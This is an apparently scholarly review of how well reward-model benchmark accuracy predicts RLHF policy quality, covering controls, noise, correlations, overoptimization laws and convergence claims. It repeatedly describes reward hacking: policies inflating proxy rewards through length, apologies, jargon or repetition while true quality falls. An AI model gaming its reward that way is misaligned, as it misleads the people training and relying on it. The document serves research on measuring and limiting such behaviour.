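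Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied online DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs of answers from the current policy and has the reward model label them. They compared two kinds of generative reward model on creative writing, one that reasons before giving a verdict and one that gives only the verdict. The reasoning models were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, yet the verdict-only models produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings, the exception being the one with the smallest policy.

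The experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of reward model were also trained differently. The gold judge was a verdict-only model, which may have biased the results towards verdict-only reward models, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. Still, accuracy has now failed to identify the better reward model under PPO, RLOO and online DPO, so the problem does not seem specific to one algorithm. None of these studies trained policies from the same initial model with the same reward models under two very different algorithms and published both sets of results. Without that comparison, a team that validates its benchmark with DPO has little basis for claiming that it predicts performance under PPO.

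### What to hold fixed and what to vary

Within one setup, only the reward model should differ between runs. Using the same prompts and code is simple, but three other controls are easy to get wrong.

Reward models score on different scales, so the same KL penalty coefficient β restrains the policy more in some runs than in others. Doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. To correct for this, Shang and colleagues rescaled the scores in each training batch to the same mean and standard deviation. Without rescaling, a reward model may appear to be the best only because its scale suited the chosen β.

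Every reward model also needs the same number of tuning runs. Otherwise, reporting the best checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues did, favors the reward models with more runs. If repeated runs with one reward model have a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five will average about 0.6 points above a typical run, which is half the gap between the best and worst of the nine sound, matched policies in the RewardBench 2 experiment.

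The stopping rule can change which reward model looks better. Raychev and colleagues compared two policies trained with reasoning reward models, one reward model with extra training as a judge and one without. The policy trained with the first reward model reached a higher peak, an Elo rating of 803, but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the other policy was at 542. Reporting the peak instead of the last step would therefore favor a different reward model. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated control tasks, where the last policy in an unstable run could be far from the best one. Selecting a checkpoint on separate validation data, with a fixed limit on the amount of checking, was more reliable. Researchers should choose the stopping rule before training starts and keep the data for selecting checkpoints separate from the final test.

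The random seed, by contrast, has to vary. When the Llama 1B policy trained on WildChat prompts with internlm2-1.8b as the reward model, its improvement had a standard deviation of 0.92 across three runs, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 for the other 12 reward models. With that much variation, a single run could have made internlm2-1.8b look either mediocre or very bad.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) compares reinforcement-learning methods using the same seeds for each, so their runs can be paired. Three seeds are too few to show that one method beats another. With three pairs, the test the paper uses, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, even if the same method wins every time. With seven pairs, the minimum is 0.016. In a benchmark study, running more seeds doesn't increase the number of reward models in the correlation.

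To support a claim beyond one setup, a study also has to vary the initial policy and the algorithm while keeping the same reward models. The initial policies should come from different model families, since results from the two Llama policies agreed with each other far better than either agreed with OLMo's. The study should report correlation and regret separately for each setup. Qwen's typical improvement was about nine times as large as OLMo's, so a figure pooled across all the policies would mostly reflect differences between the initial policies.

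## How the quality of the trained policy is measured

A validation study also needs to measure how good each trained policy is. Errors in that measurement can hide a real correlation or produce a false one.

### Votes, tests, judges and gold reward models

| Measure | Cost | Noise | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | High | High, because voters disagree | Voters may choose answers that only look good |
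| Task scores | Low, if a program marks the answers | Depends on the number of questions | Covers only tasks with checkable answers |
| Judge model | Low to moderate | Fairly low | Favours some styles and model families |
| Gold reward model | Very low | None for a given answer | Its mistakes count as the truth |

Human votes come closest to measuring what RLHF is meant to improve, but even 12,190 of them were too few to put four of the nine policies in PPE in a reliable order. Task scores cost less to collect than votes, but they are noisier than they look. If a policy can answer a share p of all questions of some kind, its score on a test of n such questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 28% on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points. Some of this error cancels out when policies are compared on the same test, because an unusually hard set of questions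 lowers all their scores.

A judge model can compare answers to open-ended prompts, but training may push a policy towards answers that the judge rates unreliably or too generously. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on pairs of stories from Reddit, and it picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. In one of their settings, though, 94% of the stories from a policy's top-rated checkpoint had the same opening line. A judge that compares stories for one prompt at a time can't detect this repetition. A second judge model compared policies trained with verdict-only and reasoning reward models, and preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases. The 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%, which is too wide to confirm or contradict the gold judge's preference.

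A gold reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, but the score can be wrong. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples to choose from, the reward model under test picked "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 samples, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the experiment counts as an improvement because its gold score is 0.55.

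### How quality rises and then falls

The same 2022 paper introduced the use of a gold reward model to trace overoptimization. Tracking quality throughout training requires many precise measurements, and human labels for all of them would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each small reward model and recorded the policy's gold score as optimization proceeded.

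They measured distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

α describes the early gain and β the later decline (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient). The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the initial policy's score at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the initial score at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

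Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold scores of policies trained against them declined later and less. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

These formulas also show when the stopping point matters for a ranking. If two reward models have the same α, the one with the smaller β is ahead at every distance beyond d = 1, so stopping anywhere past that point gives the same order. This roughly held for reinforcement learning in the 2022 experiments, where α hardly varied with reward model size. Reward models from different developers may differ in both α and β, and then their curves can cross.

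Later work has found the same rise and fall with DPO and related methods, and *RePO* (2025) found a similar one using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual comparison of average gold and proxy scores misses disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which affect training most.

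The newest scaling law adds the amount of preference data as a variable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. More optimization stops helping once K exceeds about log M. Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward models, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of finished answers, and name policy training as a next step.

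A decline can also show up in ordinary task scores. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model during GRPO training on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model had lost 141 correct answers and gained four on a set of 320 questions. Its answers had also become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

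### The best checkpoint and the last one

A study that reports only each policy's best checkpoint omits any decline after it. Raychev and colleagues usually rated 47 snapshots of each policy over about 460 training steps. From peak to last snapshot, policies trained with verdict-only reward models lost an average of 60 Elo points, and those trained with reasoning reward models lost 130. The verdict-only policies led by an average of 126 points at their peaks and by nearly 200 at the last snapshot, so comparing only the peaks would miss more than a third of the final difference.

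Stopping every run at the same step doesn't make the policies comparable either. With one size of reasoning reward model, the largest policy peaked around step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. A comparison at step 460 would therefore measure some policies near their peak and others long after it.

A researcher who reports peak scores also assumes that a developer would find the peak, which requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's own score. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint in their PPO experiment for RewardBench 2, so readers can't tell from the published scores which reward models would have ruined a policy in a longer run. If a study publishes scores for both the peak and the last checkpoint, readers can see how much the results depend on stopping training in time.

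### Ten reward models with flipped labels

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) contains the largest simulation of how benchmark accuracy relates to policy quality. The team collected 112,400 preference pairs from public datasets and held out 7,052 for validation. They made ten versions of the training data, each with a different share of the labels flipped, and trained a reward model on each. All ten reward models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the initial policy. The team then optimized a policy against each reward model, once with best-of-1,280 and once with PPO without a KL penalty.

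Each reward model served in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of a gold and a proxy reward model. For each pair, accuracy is the share of RewardBench items on which the proxy agrees with the gold model. The outcome is policy regret, the quality lost by training on the proxy instead of the gold model. Exact policy regret requires the best possible policy within a KL limit, which nobody can compute, so the team used the normalized drop ratio:

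(gold score of the proxy's policy − gold score of the initial policy) / (gold score of the gold model's policy − gold score of the initial policy)

If the initial policy scores 0, the gold model's policy scores 2.0 and the proxy's policy scores 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. A higher ratio is better, despite its name.

The table gives the correlations between accuracy and this ratio. Its last column, the mean reciprocal rank, measures how well accuracy identifies the proxy that trains the best policy. The most accurate proxy scores 1 if it trained the best policy, ½ if it trained the second best, and so on. Picking one of the nine proxies at random would score 0.31 on average.

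| Optimization | Pearson | Spearman | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| PPO, no KL penalty (main result) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| PPO, no KL penalty (appendix) | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Accuracy has some value here, but the 90 pairs come from only ten reward models. The 95% interval around the PPO correlation of 0.64 would be 0.50 to 0.75 with 90 independent pairs, but 0.02 to 0.91 with only ten. The two rows without a KL penalty also have different Spearman correlations, 0.61 and 0.48, even though Wen and colleagues describe the same reward models and setting for both, and they don't explain the difference. They conclude that a moderate KL penalty strengthens the correlation. That may be true, but the unexplained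 gap is about two-thirds the size of the increase from 0.48 to 0.67. The mean reciprocal rank falls as the penalty grows, so the higher correlation did not help to pick the best reward model.

As Wen and colleagues rewrote more of the benchmark's prompts, so that fewer matched the prompts used to test the policies, the Spearman correlation for PPO fell steadily. Best-of-N was less sensitive to changes of wording. Matching the subject of the prompts helped with best-of-N but not reliably with PPO. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, but at only 0.15 with PPO results on mathematics. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted those PPO results better, at 0.31. The team suggests that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO training.

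Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. It also made the correlation vary less from one sample of answers to the next. However, ranking five answers takes more work than ranking two, so this comparison favours the larger sets. When the team held the simulated labelling budget constant, extra answers still helped a little with best-of-N but gave no significant advantage with PPO.

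### What the simulation leaves out

A simulation allows measurements on a scale that would be impractical with human judges. The best-of-N part alone required almost 35 million sampled answers. The researchers also know exactly why their reward models differ, because they flipped the labels themselves.

Random flips, however, produce only one kind of error. If people prefer answer A with probability P and a share f of the labels is flipped, the share of labels that favour A becomes

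(1 − f)·P + f·(1 − P)

With P at 73% and f at 20%, the labels still favour the better answer 64% of the time, so a reward model with enough data would learn the right order, but with smaller gaps in score. Flips make learning slower and noisier, but they do not cause a reward model to favour something irrelevant.

Real preference data can teach a reward model a bias that a policy can exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy can then raise its score by apologizing in every answer, and training the reward model on more data with the same bias would not fix the problem.

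Even among their own reward models, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy alone did not predict overoptimization. They worked out what should happen if a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case the expected gold score is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, and it never falls as the proxy score rises. The fraction s follows from accuracy:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√s)/π

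At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real, and at 90%, about nine tenths is. The best-of-N results included clear exceptions. Policies hardly declined under heavy optimization when the reward model with clean labels served as gold, but nearly all of them declined, at similar levels of accuracy, when the one with 15% flipped labels did.

The team tried two other sources of error, but only with best-of-N, so all the evidence for PPO comes from flipped labels. One set of reward models varied the size of the base model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the other varied how much of the training data was used. The correlation was much lower in the second set, possibly because its reward models were so similar, which would be another case of range restriction.

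The gold model in this simulation is also unusually easy to imitate, because it has the same architecture and size as the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally make the gold model much larger, because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. A larger gold model would still differ from people, though, because models judge more consistently, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that a gold reward model can't represent any difference between people's labels and what they actually want.

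### How noise weakens a correlation

Even an unbiased measure lowers the observed correlation if it is noisy. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences. If the errors in the benchmark score and in the policy's measured quality are independent, then on average

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

The scores of the nine sound, matched policies in the RewardBench 2 experiment have a standard deviation of about 0.39 points. If noise from training and testing has a standard deviation of 0.3, it accounts for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.153, which leaves a reliability of 0.41. Under the attenuation formula, a true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as 0.8 × √0.41, or about 0.5, even if the benchmark score had no error.

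Accounting for benchmark error would barely change this result, because nearly all the attenuation comes from the policies. With 1,865 prompts, a RewardBench 2 score has a sampling error of roughly one point. The nine scores have a standard deviation of 5.9, so their reliability is about 0.97.

Reliability also depends on which policies are in the study. A test that separates good policies from ruined ones almost perfectly can still be nearly useless for ranking the good ones. With the three spoiled reward models included, the scores of the 12 matched policies have a standard deviation of 6.4, so the same noise of 0.3 gives a reliability of 0.998.

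Adding test questions reduces only the noise that comes from testing. *Why2Speak* (2026) finds that the differences between repeated training runs exceeded the differences between the reward objectives it was comparing, and argues that the unit of such an experiment is the training run, not the test question. If all the noise in the RewardBench 2 example came from training, averaging three runs per reward model would raise the reliability to 0.68, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.66.

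Researchers can also correct the observed correlation for measurement error by dividing it by the square root of the reliability, but this works badly with nine policies. The observed correlation already has a wide interval, and estimating reliability from a few repeated runs adds more uncertainty, so the corrected value can exceed 1.

### Shared prompts and shared judges

The attenuation formula fails if the two measures share errors, and the observed correlation may then be too high. If e is the correlation between their errors, the formula gains a second term:

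e × √[(1 − reliability of the score) × (1 − reliability of the outcome)]

If the benchmark and the outcome test each have a reliability of 0.6 and their errors are independent, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.18. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it appears as 0.38. Two common sources of shared error are using the same prompts for both and using the same model to label the benchmark and judge the policies.

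Kim and colleagues provide enough data to examine the first. They compared 16 designs for a mathematics benchmark, varying where the right and wrong answers came from, how many there were and how to score them. They tested 14 reward models, nine that score whole answers and five that score each step of a solution, with two initial policies. For each reward model they drew a best-of-N curve up to N = 1,024 and compared it with the curve for an ideal choice:

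γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the ideal curve)

They call γ the degree of overoptimization. It is 0 if the reward model selects answers as well as the gold standard does, and about 1 if the selected answers are no better than the initial policy's average answer. γ counts any shortfall in gain, even if quality never falls, so it is closer to policy regret than to the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

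Scores on RewardBench's original mathematics format, which pairs one human solution with one wrong answer from GPT-4, explained only 3% of the variance in γ for one policy. Scores from comparing three right and three wrong answers from various models explained up to 94%. Part of the problem with the original format was that a reward model could tell right from wrong by length alone. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 after GPT-4o rewrote them step by step.

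Because of cost, the team ran PPO with only ten reward models for the first policy and nine for the second. For the first policy, I recalculated the correlation with PPO results from the published scores, and it is 0.06 for the RewardBench format and 0.91 for the best of the 16 designs. Williams' test gives a p-value of 0.003 for the difference, which stays below 0.05 when multiplied by 15 to correct for picking the best design. This is good evidence that RewardBench's mathematics format was poor.

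The paper's warning about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it, has weaker support. The design that best matched γ had a correlation of 0.86 with PPO results, slightly below the highest correlation of any design, 0.91. Kim and colleagues take such differences as a sign that a benchmark can fit γ too closely, but chance could easily explain this gap (Williams' test, p = 0.34).

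The ten reward models gave PPO scores that ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2% on 500 problems, but best-of-64 scores that ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%. The same amount of noise therefore makes up a much larger share of the differences between PPO scores. When a correlation is lower under PPO than under best-of-N, as in the flipped-label experiment, part of the reason may be that the PPO scores are less reliable.

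All 16 designs and the PPO test use the same MATH500 problems. Best-of-64 also has an independent test of 390 translated problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. The design that best matched γ correlates at 0.97 with best-of-64 results on MATH500 and at 0.96 on the Chinese problems, so sharing prompts seems to have done little harm there. There is no such check for PPO, where rewriting the prompts weakened the correlation in the flipped-label experiment. Such overlap is common. Malik and colleagues list nine benchmarks, counting PPE's two parts separately, and mark only PPE's human votes and RewardBench 2 as using unseen prompts.

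The second source of shared error appears in the safety experiment by Kim and colleagues, where GPT-4o-mini both sorted the benchmark's answers into good and bad and judged whether the selected answers refused or complied. Any consistent mistake it makes about refusals raises the correlation for their benchmark but not for rival benchmarks with other labels. LMArena warns that labels from a judge model introduce bias even if people check them afterwards.

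Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM for both labelling and judging, which should have favoured accuracy as a predictor, yet no correlation reached 0.4. When the judge is shared, a low correlation is therefore more convincing than a high one.

Using judges from several model families makes it easier to detect when a judge favors its own family. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses two gold reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. Their scores correlate at 0.925, but the Qwen-based model gives Qwen's answers an extra 0.05 standard deviations. The paper reports one set of its results for each gold model, their average and a judge model, and all four point in the same direction.

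## Claims about the speed and stability of training

Some papers claim that a higher score on a reward-model benchmark means the policy will improve faster or more steadily during training. Many papers call this "better convergence", but they use the term for at least four different outcomes, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four meanings of convergence

| Meaning | What a paper has to record |
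|---|---|
| The reward curve flattens. | The reward model's score at each step |
| True quality reaches a set level by a given step. | The level, and an independent measure of quality at regular steps |
| The policy does not collapse. | The same measure up to the last step of every run |
| Repeated runs end in the same place. | The final quality of several runs with different seeds |

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, uses "convergence" to mean that the reward has leveled off. It describes the total reward as approaching convergence by steps 700 to 800, when further gains had become small. The reward can level off even if the policy's answers are poor.

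A rising reward curve is not evidence for the other three outcomes, because training raises the reward in failed runs too. For example, the smallest reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* mostly rewarded longer answers. The reward model isn't always the cause of the failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, lists three bugs that make training reward rise while quality on held-out prompts falls. One is that the training code and the evaluation code format the prompt differently.

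Measuring true quality once, early in training, doesn't rule out a later drop. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares runs with and without a controller that rebalances the reward when the policy starts to exploit one part of it. After one epoch, the two versions were within a point of each other. Between epochs 2 and 5, the win rate of one of the runs without the controller fell by 8.10 percentage points.

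A single run also can't show that repeated runs agree. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a policy with one billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. When they used a standard variant of GRPO, the policy's win rate against human-written summaries averaged 21.0% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much noise, two runs with the same reward model would differ by about six points on average. If two reward models were each tried once, a gap of that size would be very little evidence that one was better.

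### Reward variance

Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but the speed of training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure those gaps by the reward variance. For a prompt x, this is

Var(x) = average of [r(x, y) − average score for x]²

where both averages are over answers y that the policy writes. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy. Reward variance is therefore low if the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, even if it separates unlikely answers widely.

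Their main theorem concerns the time it takes for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount. That time is at least proportional to

(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. Low variance makes the gradient small, and Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

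The theorem guarantees that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. Two follow-up papers claim more than this. *ReDit* (2025) describes training time as inversely proportional to the variance, and *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) takes the theorem to show that higher variance leads to faster training. Both then alter the rewards to raise their variance, which *ReDit* does by adding random noise. *MMR1* (2025) does prove that the expected improvement is at least proportional to the variance for REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. However, this is an improvement in the reward model's score, which may not be an improvement in true quality.

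A small example shows how a perfectly accurate reward model can be the slower one to learn from. Suppose a policy has ten prompts, each with one good answer (true reward 1) and one bad answer (true reward 0), and at first it gives each answer half the time. Reward model A prefers the good answer on all ten prompts, but only by 0.02 points. Reward model B prefers the good answer on eight prompts and the bad answer on two, always by a full point. If training can adjust each answer separately and there is no KL penalty, the probability p of the higher-scoring answer grows at the rate

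dp/dt = 2g · p²(1 − p)²

where g is the gap between the two scores. The reward variance is g² · p(1 − p).

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Initial reward variance | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Time for average true reward to rise from 0.5 to 0.7 | 90 | 4 |
| Limit of average true reward | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The policy reaches 0.7 more than 20 times sooner when trained with B than with A. But B also trains the policy to give the wrong answer to two of the prompts, so the policy trained with A catches up after about 160 units of time and keeps improving. Which reward model is better therefore depends on when training stops.

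Multiplying all of A's scores by 50 would remove its disadvantage. Razin and colleagues similarly rescaled every reward model in their experiments to the same mean and standard deviation on 5,000 sampled answers. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of the scores for each prompt, so in this example the policy would learn as fast from A as from B on every prompt. A single scaling factor can't help if a reward model has small gaps between scores on some prompts and large gaps on others, and no rescaling helps if the gaps are zero. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that in 57% of training groups, all eight sampled answers were right or all eight were wrong, which left almost no usable signal in those groups.

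### Six reward models and a perfect score

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs, some written by the policy and some from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which left every ranking correct but removed most of the variance. They then used RLOO to train the policy three times with each of the six, and three times with ArmoRM itself.

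| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM (gold) | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

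The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM, the standard used to judge the result. After that, the gains in true reward from the learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from ArmoRM.

After one epoch, which in this setup covered half of the 8,284 prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The published Spearman coefficients are possible only with six data points, so these correlations exclude the ArmoRM runs. The Fisher interval for the 0.83 correlation is 0.07 to 0.98.

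In four further versions of the experiment, all with a one-billion-parameter Pythia policy, reward variance still had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.94 with the gain in training reward, but its correlation with the gain in true reward was much weaker than in the main experiment, at 0.26 to 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy usually had a higher correlation, at 0.94 in the main experiment and 0.29 to 0.89 in the others.

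Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the gain in true reward in the main experiment, but that figure depends almost entirely on the artificial reward model, which has a leverage of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship varies with the choice of reward models. The other five reward models can't show whether variance or accuracy on the policy's answers explains the gain, because both rank them in the same order. The experiment confirms that an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly, but not that such reward models are common.

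### Four public reward models

Razin and colleagues also trained six initial policies with each of four public reward models, repeating each pairing three times, for 72 RLOO runs. The results for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy show how misleading a reward curve can be.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Reward variance | Gain in training reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
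| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.518 | 0.288 | 0.167 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.419 | 0.331 | 0.140 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.527 | 0.384 | 0.131 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.540 | 0.583 | 0.094 |

Ranking the four reward models by their gain in training reward gives the reverse of their true order. RM-Gemma-2B, the worst of the four, had the largest gain, so anyone who saw only the reward curves would have picked it.

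RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the largest gain in training reward for all six policies, but its gain in true reward was always the lowest or second lowest. The correlation between variance and the gain in true reward, calculated from the published scores, ranges from −0.56 to 0.23 across the six policies. Each correlation is based on only four reward models, but none of the correlations suggests that variance alone can identify a good one. RewardBench did better. Its top scorer, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, gave the largest gain in true reward for four of the six policies, though one of those leads was within the noise.

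Reward variance is still useful as a warning. Razin and colleagues estimated it from ten answers to each of 500 prompts, which takes no training. A developer can make the same estimate before a run and reject a reward model that gives the policy's answers nearly identical scores. A public benchmark can't provide this estimate because its answers come from other models.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

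Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that policies did best with moderately accurate reward models. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The models had 60 to 770 million parameters, and the questions came from the QA-FEEDBACK dataset, which has 3,853 training examples. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Their accuracy varied because the team trained them for different numbers of steps, from two to 5,730. The team then evaluated the policies with three other reward models.

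| Task | Accuracy of the reward models used in training (%) | Accuracy of the evaluator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69 | 69.6 |
| Factuality | 64–77 | 77.8 |
| Completeness | 44–70 | 70.9 |

The evaluators were barely more accurate than the best reward models they were meant to check, and they were wrong on 22% to 30% of test items. The published settings list only one random seed, and the results appear as surface plots of the top-performing policies, without error bars. Under those conditions, a less accurate reward model can easily come first by luck. If ten equally good reward models are tried once each, the most accurate one has a one in ten chance of coming first. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for all three tasks and all three sizes of T5, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but these comparisons are not independent.

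They suggest that the best reward models helped by giving more varied rewards, which would fit the theory of reward variance. But the best reward model's scores varied more than those of the most accurate one only for relevance and completeness, and varied less for factuality. The spread of rewards over a whole training run is also a different quantity from the variance between answers to one prompt.

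If there really is a best level of accuracy, an ordinary correlation can miss it. Suppose five reward models have accuracies of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80%, and their policies have quality scores of 1, 4, 5, 4 and 1. Accuracy determines quality perfectly, through the formula

quality = 5 − [(accuracy − 70)/5]²

yet the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both zero. A study of only the three weakest reward models would find a Pearson correlation of 0.96, and a study of only the three strongest would find −0.96. A scatter plot shows the curve immediately. To confirm that it is real, researchers would need repeated runs at the supposed peak and at the highest accuracy, to check that quality falls between them by more than the noise.

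### Accuracy changes during training

A reward model's benchmark score stays the same throughout policy training, because neither the reward model nor the test items change. But the policy's answers change, and the reward model's accuracy on them can fall. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why. A reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, so its training finds the best fit for the answers in its data, which usually come from the initial policy. Once the policy writes different answers, a different fit would be better. Collecting more labels on the old answers only makes the estimate of the old fit more precise.

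Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same labelled pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

weight = [current probability of the preferred answer × current probability of the rejected answer] / [the same product under the initial policy]

If the policy has become three times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's weight is 1.5. For language models, the team had to flatten the weights heavily because the raw ratios for whole answers vary enormously.

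In a toy task with two-dimensional actions instead of text, the first reward model quickly became inaccurate as the policy changed, and true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with the weights restored its accuracy and let the policy keep improving. On Reddit summaries, the method raised a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.9% to 73.6% over three seeds. But the team also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. In a test with a single seed, that change alone gave about two thirds of the improvement, so the higher win rate is only indirect evidence that the original reward model had become inaccurate.

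Ono and colleagues measured the decline in language models directly. As their summarization policy moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. The reward model's scores kept rising while the gold reward collapsed. Some of the fall in accuracy could be harmless, because pairs become harder to rank as the policy's answers grow more alike, but that would not explain the collapse in gold reward. On a chatbot task, the same training method lowered a Qwen policy's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%.

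Such a decline is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tracked a reward on 25,600 answers that a changing policy gave to questions with known answers. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy never learned to inflate its reward above its accuracy. The run was short, and how quickly a reward model becomes unreliable probably depends on the task and how far the policy moves.

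A fixed test set can be misleading even before training starts. Of the five learned reward models in the main experiment by Razin and colleagues, the one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback answers and the least accurate on the policy's own answers. A benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to the first steps of training and a worse one to the last. To check this, researchers have to label new answers from the policy at several stages of the run.

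### What a convergence claim needs

Researchers should choose the level of quality that counts as success before training starts. A different level can reverse the result, so a team that chooses it after seeing the curves can choose which reward model wins. In the example with ten prompts, reward model B wins at a level of 0.7, but only A ever reaches 0.85.

The curves should plot true quality, measured independently of the reward model, from the first training step to a last step the team also fixed in advance. The whole curve matters because a final score doesn't show how quickly a policy improved, and the step at which it passed the chosen level doesn't show whether it later collapsed.

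Claims about stability need more seeds than claims about average quality, because collapses may be rare. If three runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Ten successful runs lower the upper limit to 26%, and 30 lower it to about 10%.

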